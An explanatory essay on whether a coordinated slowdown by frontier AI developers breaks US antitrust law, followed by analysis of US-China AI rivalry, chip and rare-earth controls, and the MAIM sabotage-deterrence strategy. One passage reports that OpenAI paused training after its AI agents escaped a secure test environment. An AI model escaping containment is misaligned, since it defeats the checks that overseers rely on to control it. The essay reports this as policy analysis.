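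Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him that day, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Two days later Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting work. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

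### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, which would make a subscription worth less. They are asking for a jury trial, a court order against the alleged agreement, and treble damages (three times any losses they can prove).

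Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely entirely on executives' public statements and press articles, and have no leaked emails, secret witnesses or minutes of meetings. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that the talk of a waiver proves the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and that going ahead without one proves intent.

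The plaintiffs don't allege that the companies' safety fears are fake, and they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to profit-making companies making safety decisions through private agreements, and argues that AI could kill everyone if they control safety this way.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that the companies agreed to anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest a real agreement, because rivals often behave alike without one. Four executives can all think AI should advance more slowly without any of them promising to delay a model. The statements the Associated Press quotes contain no speed limit, start date or penalty. Lehane's confirmation is better evidence because it shows private contact between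 the companies, but they could have spent those weeks on safety tests without discussing release dates.

However, a company that makes the proposal in public can still face an antitrust case. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. On a call with investors, the company had described the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC called this an invitation to collude, though the rival hadn't accepted.

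The plaintiffs' argument about the waiver is less persuasive. If courts treated a request for legal permission as a sign of guilt, careful companies would stop asking. Amodei and Altman also run different companies, and Altman may have been more confident that the planned work was legal.

Even if there was an agreement, the subscribers would have to show that it harmed them, which means estimating how good the companies' models would have been without it. News coverage of the case describes only the complaint, whose claims remain allegations.

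### Why courts distrust limits on output

A court would first have to find an agreement, because the relevant part of the Sherman Act doesn't apply to a company acting alone. It would then consider what kind of agreement the companies had made. Courts usually treat a promise between competitors to limit output as per se illegal, like price-fixing, because the two have the same effect.

Suppose three companies each sell 100 tons of salt at $10 a ton. Without ever discussing price, they agree to sell only 80 tons each, which raises the price to $13. Each company then takes in $1,040 instead of $1,000 and has less salt to produce.

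A pause in AI development could work similarly. Developers would save the cost of training new models while customers went on paying for the old ones. Under the per se rule, even excellent reasons for pausing wouldn't be a defense.

Courts make an exception for products that couldn't exist without some agreement between competitors. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered limits on how many college football games could appear on television. It declined to condemn the limits automatically, because sports teams have to agree on rules before they can play. The NCAA still lost, because the limits weren't necessary for playing football.

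AI developers would have trouble using this exception, because they already sell models without any agreement to pause. They might argue that nobody will be able to sell AI after a catastrophe, but to agree, a judge would have to accept a prediction about an event that has never happened.

### Is safety a defense?

If a court applied the rule of reason, developers could explain why a pause was worthwhile, but they might not be able to justify it by the danger it was meant to reduce.

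In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended an ethics rule that barred members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheaper, worse work, and that people could die as a result. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Because Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, competitors couldn't defend their agreement by arguing otherwise.

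Developers could still argue that a shared safety test improves competition by helping customers compare models. They would have a much harder time arguing that competition should stop for six months because it might cause a disaster.

Felstead, an antitrust researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, suggests that judges might be more lenient about frontier AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. The second reason doesn't distinguish AI very well, since a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer. The size of the possible disaster is a better distinction, but a judge who accepted it would have to decide how much danger is enough, and the 1978 decision gives no help with that.

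### Four ways to coordinate a pause

Whether a pause is legal depends heavily on how developers arrange it. In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, which works as follows:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, and stops work on similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and also pause work on similar models.
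4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

During the pause, developers would also stop publishing related research. Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of the scheme's four versions.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
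| Pausing agreement | A contract between the developers | High, because the contract limits output |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one outside auditor | Uncertain |
| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | None for obeying the law |

Companies sometimes pause voluntarily. In late September 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time after its AI agents escaped from a secure test environment. OpenAI didn't need antitrust permission to respond to its own accident. But if it had paused because Anthropic promised to pause too, the two companies would have had an agreement subject to antitrust law.

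The mutual auditor is the hardest version to judge. Each developer signs a contract only with the auditor, but promises to pause when another developer's model fails. Suppose that each of three developers has a 10% chance of failing the tests in a given year, and that their results are independent. A developer that paused only for its own failures would have a 10% chance of pausing that year. Under the scheme, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and with six developers it is about 47%. Most pauses would happen because another developer's model failed, and a court could easily see the three separate contracts as one agreement between rivals.

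An auditor would still help. If it applied fixed tests and had no stake in the result, the developers couldn't choose to pause whenever sales were slow. Felstead thinks this could support an argument for the rule of reason, though he doesn't claim the argument would win.

OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem. The company promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares its values, cares about safety and comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but to help the other project it would have to arrange the details with a competitor, which could count as an agreement to limit output. The charter doesn't define which projects qualify, so OpenAI may never have to test this.

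### Can a pause work without an agreement?

According to Felstead, the features that make a pause effective would also prove an illegal agreement. Developers would want firm commitments, inspections, penalties for cheating, and a duty to report failed tests. A plaintiff's lawyer could use each of these to show that the developers had agreed and on what terms. A vague understanding would be harder to prove in court but easier for any developer to abandon.

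How serious this is depends on which game the developers are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, they need penalties, so an effective pause almost has to be an agreement. In a stag hunt, reliable information might be enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms, for example, each firm can choose to pace because it sees the other pacing, and courts generally don't treat that kind of mutual adjustment as an agreement.

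Sharing information also carries some legal risk. If developers told one another their planned release dates, they could slow down together without promising to, and a court might infer an agreement from the exchange. It would be safer for an independent evaluator to publish whether each company had stayed below a safety threshold, without revealing the company's plans. Everyone, including customers and regulators, could then see which companies were holding back. This is probably the best option that doesn't require a change in the law, but it would fail if even one leading developer preferred to race.

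### Guidance and review letters

The Justice Department and the FTC could explain how they would treat cooperation on AI safety. In December 2024, they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had been in place since 2000. The guidelines included "safety zones", in which the agencies would normally presume that a collaboration was lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work.

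Those zones would be a poor fit for a pause. If three of six leading developers did research together, their work might qualify because three competitors would remain outside the agreement. But if the same three paused, the other three could keep racing. Adding more developers would make the pause more complete, but would also move it further outside a rule that depends on having plenty of competitors left.

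The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents asked them to protect AI safety work. Felstead wants the agencies to describe when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. They could do this without Congress, just as they issued a joint statement in 2014 on sharing information about cyberattacks. However, guidance doesn't bind judges, and a later administration can withdraw it.

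Developers can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department can reply that it doesn't currently intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it won't say whether it would. Even after a favorable letter, state attorneys general and subscribers like those in *Buist* could still sue.

People disagree about how much of this is necessary. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead argued that the mere perception of legal risk can deter cautious companies from cooperating. Miller, a lawyer at V&E, replies in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. He points to several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection.

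Their views are compatible if we separate safety work from a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and the Frontier Model Forum's members exchanged jailbreaks, without any exemption. Felstead himself thinks courts would probably uphold most cooperation of this kind. No such record exists for a coordinated pause, which would be much riskier to try without permission.

### Changing the law

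One American law already protects some joint research. Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 because it feared antitrust lawsuits were holding back American technology, and later extended it to joint production. Under the current version, courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason. If the companies notify both antitrust agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement, they can limit any damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses, and they may recover their legal fees if they win. These protections also apply to claims under similar state laws.

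This would probably cover two developers that designed safety tests together. It doesn't cover agreements that restrict the sale of a product, so it wouldn't protect a pause. Felstead suggests a narrow amendment for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and go through an open process that others can review.

The amendment could greatly reduce the damages companies owe. Suppose 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a jury finds that an unlawful six-month pause made their subscriptions worth 5% less. Each subscriber loses $1 a month, for a total of $120 million. The companies would normally owe three times that, $360 million, but would owe only $120 million if their venture had notified the agencies. The venture could still lose the case, so it has good reason to keep the pause short.

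Congress could also create an antitrust exemption. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for AI. The draft would protect companies that exchange "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" to investigate, prevent or reduce that risk. The institute also proposes letting the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect.

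The draft would clearly allow the safety conversations Amodei described, but it may not allow a pause, because a promise not to release a model is not information or, in the usual sense, assistance. Legislators who want to permit a pause would have to say so in the bill. It would also be wise to include an explicit prohibition if they don't want to permit one.

Congress has come fairly close to giving AI companies a narrow antitrust exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured one in the annual defense bill at one stage in 2026. When the *Buist* plaintiffs sued in September, they noted that Congress had not enacted any exemption.

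The simplest legal solution is a law that requires every frontier developer to stop at a specified danger level. A company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its competitors. The law would also bind developers that refused to sign an agreement. Otherwise, the least worried company might determine how fast the others move. Elected officials would make the decision, as the *Buist* plaintiffs want. But the law would be slow to pass, and an American law wouldn't by itself stop developers abroad.

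| Remedy | Would it protect a pause? | Could customers still sue under antitrust law? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | It might make a government lawsuit less likely | Yes |
| Business review letter | Only against the Justice Department, and only for the plan it reviewed | Yes |
| Cooperative research law | Not without an amendment | Yes, but usually for actual losses only |
| Exemption | Only if the text covers pauses | Not over conduct it covers |
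| Law binding every developer | Yes | Not successfully, if the companies only did what it required |

The European Union already has part of a binding system. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report on them, though it doesn't set a speed for the industry. On 16 September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the EU would bring AI developers together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace frontier development, according to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026).

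### The case against an exemption

American officials were much less welcoming. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He feared that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let established companies stop competing with one another. Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

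David Sacks, the Trump adviser, had already accused Anthropic of using regulation to protect itself from competition. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". His administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Ferguson's worry is reasonable, but it applies much more to some kinds of pause than to others. Suppose the leading developers have reached a capability of 100 on some scale and a start-up has reached 70. A ban on all training would protect the leaders' position by keeping the start-up 30 points behind for as long as the ban lasted. A limit at 100 would tend to weaken their position, because the start-up could catch up while they waited. If the leaders paused by private agreement, without new regulation, the start-up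 would be free to keep training.

Critics of corporate power are suspicious too. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, but also proposes a way to structure safety talks. The companies have given critics some grounds for distrust. Amodei publicly asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations, but Law360 describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

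The carmakers' smog agreement is a good reason to take this distrust seriously. The government had encouraged the companies to cooperate, then accused them of using their joint program to delay pollution controls. A sincere developer should be willing to accept conditions that would hinder a cartel. For example, a waiver could expire after a year, require a government observer at every meeting and forbid any discussion of prices. If the companies refused such terms without a good reason, their critics would have a much stronger case.

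Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports a different objection from Europe's top antitrust enforcer, that competition makes AI less risky. Competition probably reduces some risks. Customers can leave a developer whose model is unreliable, and a flaw in one model does less damage if people use several. But customers have little reason to leave a developer because its model endangers strangers, and in most of the race models more competition makes a shared disaster more likely. The enforcer also said AI companies need to be regulated. That fits von der Leyen's proposal quite well, because public authorities could limit the most dangerous work while companies kept competing over everything else.

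### What antitrust experts think

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reports antitrust experts' views on agreements between rivals to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption, but the most common view was that guidance from the agencies would be useful. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts itself. It didn't attribute answers to individual experts or tally them, so the survey is better evidence of the arguments than of how common each view is.

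Several experts thought the rule of reason could already handle genuine cooperation. One suggested working through a technical standards organization. Another favored a prompt business review letter but warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

One expert argued that agencies should not weigh safety against lost competition at all. Citing the *Professional Engineers* decision, the expert said that if safety could excuse a restraint, companies would ask for the same treatment for whatever other social goal was popular. The expert still wanted guidance, because an agency can correct guidance more easily than Congress can repeal an exemption. But if the agencies can't count safety as a benefit, their guidance can do little for a pause whose only purpose is safety.

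At least one respondent thought that explicit coordination needs an exemption or guidance, to avoid a slippery slope. Another thought the debate was about the wrong tool and wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly, because developers had already shown that their incentives don't favor safety. Direct regulation would be the better way to get a long pause. For a short one, developers could at least give the Justice Department a written plan with a trigger, an end date and an independent evaluator. A senior American official has said that enforcers need to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem, and an essay calling for a slowdown doesn't give them enough to judge.

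## When does a state's AI policy become an attack on a rival?

A government can seriously damage a rival's AI industry without breaking international law. It can also frighten a rival without meaning to, so we need to ask both whether a measure is lawful and how the rival sees it.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) how states that want only to be safe can end up as enemies. In a security dilemma, many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. If they respond by arming, the first state may be no safer than before.

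Suppose two countries each want their military to be 10% stronger than the other's, just in case. If both start at a strength of 100 and take turns overtaking each other, the stronger one will reach about 260 after ten turns, though neither planned to attack. Jervis called this the spiral model. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) stresses that this spiral can lead even states with compatible goals into war.

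In Jervis's account, the danger depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

| | Others can tell defense from offense | Others can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Defending is easier** | Safest, because states can protect themselves without alarming anyone | A dilemma, but states can feel safe without arming heavily |
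| **Attacking is easier** | Aggression is tempting, but others will probably get some warning | Most dangerous, because even peaceful states prepare to strike first |

A tank can defend a border or cross it, but a fortress can't invade a neighbor. Jervis used the outbreak of the First World War to illustrate why beliefs about attack matter. Europeans had learned from quick German victories in 1866 and 1870 to expect the attacker to win, so waiting seemed dangerous.

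Most AI development is hard to classify as offensive or defensive. The same data center can train a model that designs medicines or one that plans air strikes, and a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's. Some measures are clearly defensive, though, such as repairing those flaws or giving a power grid manual controls. It is still unclear whether AI will help attackers more than defenders.

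### What international law allows

International law classifies hostile acts by what they do, not by how much they offend the other state. A state may do many unfriendly things, such as expelling diplomats or ending aid, because it has no legal duty to refrain from them. Lawyers call such acts retorsion.

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal but is excused because the other state broke the law first. It must be proportionate and aimed at getting the other state to comply, and it can't involve force. In 1978, for example, French police kept passengers from leaving a Pan Am plane in Paris because the airline had switched to a smaller aircraft in London. The United States responded by preparing to ban some Air France flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators decided that Pan Am was entitled to switch planes and that the American response was permissible.

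Unlawful intervention means coercing another state over something it has a right to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. The United Nations Charter also prohibits the use of force, except in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval.

In a 1986 case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had used force by arming and training Nicaraguan rebels, and had unlawfully intervened by funding them. The United States had also stopped its aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota by 90% and then imposed a trade embargo, none of which the court considered an unlawful intervention. But the embargo did violate a commercial treaty between the two countries, so severe economic pressure can be lawful under the general rules and still breach a specific agreement.

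| Measure | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Subsidies and research funding | Lawful, though trade rules restrict some subsidies |
| Bans on a rival's products in government systems | Usually lawful |
| Export controls on chips or rare earths | Neither force nor, usually, intervention; they may break trade rules unless a security exception applies |
| Spying and stealing models | No general ban on spying, but a crime under national laws; some methods may violate sovereignty |
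| Cyberattacks that disrupt training without physical damage | Disputed; possibly an unlawful intervention |
| Destroying a data center | A use of force |

### Subsidies, bans and theft

Subsidies mostly build up a country's own abilities, but governments can attach conditions that hold back a rival. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for making chips in the United States. It also barred recipients from substantially expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years. In 2024, China set up a third state fund for its own chip industry, with about $47 billion.

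In late October 2026 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article from the state-run Global Times on People's Daily Online. The order cited risks to data security and supply chains. Companies could still use the models, and Microsoft had already offered one to its customers. China has made similar decisions. In 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron. Each government evidently thinks it may choose what runs on its own computers, so neither has much basis for calling such a ban an attack.

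Stealing a rival's AI secrets is a harmful tactic, even though international law doesn't generally prohibit spying. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. Under international law, a government is responsible for such a theft only if it directed the theft or adopted it as its own. The same rule makes it hard to blame China for its companies' distillation of American models. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies. They didn't promise to stop spying for national security, and a frontier model's weights could be valuable for both commercial and security purposes.

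### American chip controls

The most important American measure limits China's access to chips for training AI. In September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that in some technologies the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" instead of staying only a few generations ahead. Three weeks later the government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

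US policy has since both loosened and tightened. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would consider licenses for some advanced chips case by case. On 16 November the government tightened the rules on data centers outside China. Chinese companies that couldn't import the best chips had been able to rent them abroad. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the new rule will hurt companies that train their models this way in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand.

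According to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), the rule restricts exports to data centers that provide "significant volumes" of computing power to companies based in countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Iran and Russia. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil also need licenses for advanced chips, because American officials think chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up in China. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) adds that the rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. The rule also cancels a worldwide licensing system from the Biden administration that the Trump administration had never enforced.

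Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that American officials were preparing for a Chinese response. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later as planned, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes them as friendly. A government can therefore tighten controls without ending talks, though one friendly meeting is too little evidence to tell how the rule will affect trust.

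### Do the controls protect security?

Supporters argue that chips are the easiest part of AI to withhold, because so few companies make the best ones. A country with fewer chips can train fewer large models and run fewer copies of them, including for its military and its hackers.

There is good evidence that the controls have hindered Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In June 2025 a senior American export official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. The limits on chipmaking equipment are probably part of the reason Huawei's output was so low.

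Chips have still reached China despite the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That year, American officials began investigating Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, as part of a wider inquiry into companies suspected of diverting them to China.

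Chinese models have also stayed close to American ones. People's Daily Online cites a Stanford University report that found the best American model only 2.7% ahead in Chatbot Arena's ratings in March 2026. On a rating of around 1,500, that is about 40 points, so users would prefer the American model in roughly 56% of head-to-head comparisons. The gap might have been even smaller without the controls, so this doesn't prove that they failed. Chat ratings are also a poor guide to how many copies of a model a country can run, or how useful the model is to an army.

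How long a shortage of chips delays a country depends on how quickly developers learn to do more with less. Suppose a country has a fifth of its rival's computing power. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, the country will take about 2.3 years to match what its rival can do today. If it halves every four months, the country will take about nine months. Chip controls can still be useful when AI is advancing quickly, but governments have less time to use the lead.

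### Do they provoke self-sufficiency and distrust?

Critics argue that the controls give China a reason to build the industry that the United States wants to hold back. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to help Huawei improve its own. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. A month earlier, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had said that the company's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. Huang had an obvious interest in opposing the controls, but Chinese companies could now try to win the sales Nvidia had lost.

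China wanted its own chip industry long before the United States imposed export controls in 2022. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and announced a plan for technological independence a year later. The controls probably strengthened this policy by showing that foreign supplies were unreliable. China would probably keep pursuing self-sufficiency even if the United States lifted the controls, since a later president could bring them back.

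The controls also fit the security dilemma closely. An American official may see them as a way to keep chips from the Chinese military. A Chinese official can reasonably see them as an attempt to hold back the whole economy, since the same chips run hospitals and banks, and Sullivan had said publicly that he wanted the largest possible lead. The exemption for online retailers and social media companies may ease that suspicion a little because it suggests a narrower aim.

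*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that DeepSeek's success was a reason to race less. It compares the U.S.-China AI contest to a footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a huge head start might choose to run, but two runners side by side should agree to cancel the race. Anthropic's Dario Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from DeepSeek's success and called for tighter export controls.

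The footrace illustrates well why a close contest is frightening, but a runner can see whether the other has stopped, and a government may not be able to. Goldstein and Salib also accept that AI may have "momentum", where each step ahead is worth more than the last. They think this still gives evenly matched rivals a reason to hold back, because the first steps gain little and the other side can match them. But a government that expected to gain a permanent lead could easily conclude that it should race ahead.

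Chip controls are at least partly an adversarial tactic, because they work by making a competitor's AI worse. That alone doesn't make them wrong or illegal, since a government has no general duty to sell equipment with military uses to a rival. But the case for each control should depend on the danger it prevents. A control on chips for weapons research is much easier to defend than one meant to hold back Chinese online retailers.

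### China's rare-earth controls

China has a similar hold over rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, electric motors and some chipmaking equipment. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced large new tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven of these metals. Some carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford briefly closed a factory in Chicago.

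In October 2025 China announced much broader controls. A foreign company would need a Chinese license to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would review, case by case, exports for advanced chips and for AI with military uses. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its own controls to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries.

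American officials called China's October controls economic coercion, but the controls closely resembled American rules on foreign chips made with American technology. Each government condemned the other for using a method it defended using itself. If the United States thinks its own rules are a legitimate way to protect its security, it can't object to China's controls just because they reach foreign companies. It could object that the controls were too broad, or that their real purpose was to win a tariff dispute.

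The United States also responded much as China had to the chip controls, by spending money to reduce its dependence on the other country. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine in California, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

Trade law could in principle settle some of these disputes. The World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against an earlier set of Chinese limits on rare-earth exports in 2014, and China removed them. China filed a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022. But WTO rules make an exception for essential security interests, and the United States says each country may judge for itself when that exception applies. The WTO's appeals body also stopped working in 2019. In practice, both countries have relied on retaliation and bargaining.

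### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists expect governments to go much further than withholding supplies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, predicts that great powers will sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim would destroy the attacker in return.

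In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument in reply to critics. If AI could do AI research without people, a country might turn a small lead into overwhelming military power, and might even be able to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons. Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise not to use that power, and they would also be in danger if the country lost control of the AI. They would therefore have strong reasons to stop the project.

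States could probably sabotage a rival's frontier AI project. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most AI companies have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of chips for months or years. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to rush to build superintelligence.

Hendrycks and his colleagues think this situation would arise by itself but could easily go wrong. They propose several steps to make it more stable:

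- Governments would tell one another which AI projects they would sabotage, and keep discussing these thresholds as the technology changed.
- They would agree on a ladder of responses, from covert interference through open cyberattacks to physical attacks, so that a rival had chances to back down.
- They would build data centers far from cities, and avoid protecting them so heavily that only a missile could stop them.
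- They would let rivals check where chips were and what they were doing, at first mainly through spying and later through inspections that AI might assist.

The main threshold is an "intelligence recursion," in which many AIs develop the next generation of AI entirely by themselves.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because it threatens to stop a project early rather than to retaliate afterwards. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains why the nuclear version can't simply be copied. In its model, a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the gain is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where *I* is the attacker's loss from the strike itself, *D* is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons first. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the gain must exceed about 12 when π is 90%, but 910 when π is 10%. Weapons that can survive an attack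 therefore make both sides safer. In the model, a country that builds AI first faces no such retaliation, and MAIM is an attempt to deter it by other means.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely sabotage is to make the leading country back down, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The result is sensitive to his guesses, since 80% for each step would give 51% and 50% would give about 13%.

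### Could rivals detect a dangerous project?

A government has to know about a rival's AI project before it can stop it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centers are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much and satellites can't photograph it. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. AI development is spread over many laboratories too, and a spy who learns how much progress a rival has made may also steal its methods.

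False alarms could be as dangerous as missed warnings. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance each year of being secretly close to superintelligence, and that spies would notice this 90% of the time but raise a false alarm in 10% of other years. Only about a third of alarms would be real, and the chance of at least one false alarm within ten years would be about 63%.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information could cause a war, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They think frightened governments would be tempted to attack even without MAIM, and that inspections would at least reduce the guesswork. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond.

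Governments would worry without MAIM, as this reply says, but making sabotage the expected response to an alarm also makes each false alarm more dangerous. Inspections would help a great deal, but governments would have to agree to them first. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI, David Abecassis argues that MAIM's supporters are reasoning in a circle. They want to use the threat of sabotage to get inspections, but a state can't make that threat convincingly until it can use inspections to judge when to act.

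### Where is the line?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually. A developer could automate a little more of its research each month without giving its rivals an obvious moment to act. Strategists call this salami slicing. AI already speeds up AI research, and there may be no clear date when it can first do this work without people.

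Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly what would count as one, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Early, minor sabotage could also warn a rival that it was getting too close.

Vague threats can work, but they are more likely to deter an attack on a power grid than dangerous AI development, because a hacker who blacks out a country knows that he has done something extreme. A company that assigns another tenth of its research to AI may think it is doing ordinary business, and its government may not know about it. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Other countries could monitor these more easily, but everyone would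 have to wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI.

### Would sabotage deter anyone, or start a war?

Sabotage may only delay a project. Abecassis notes that developers can restart training from a saved copy, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the simulated crises he has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, which slowed AI development but never stopped it.

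The threat of delay may not be enough to deter a determined government. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a country and the project costs 10. If sabotage would only make the project fail, the country will go ahead unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 90%. If successful sabotage also brought other losses worth 40, such as attacks on its power stations, a chance above about 64% would be enough to deter it. But attacking power stations is much more likely to start a war than corrupting a training run.

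Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needn't stop a rival completely to be useful. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push the rival towards safer ones, and it would have to spend money on protection instead of research. This is plausible, but more modest than claiming that MAIM will prevent a bid for dominance.

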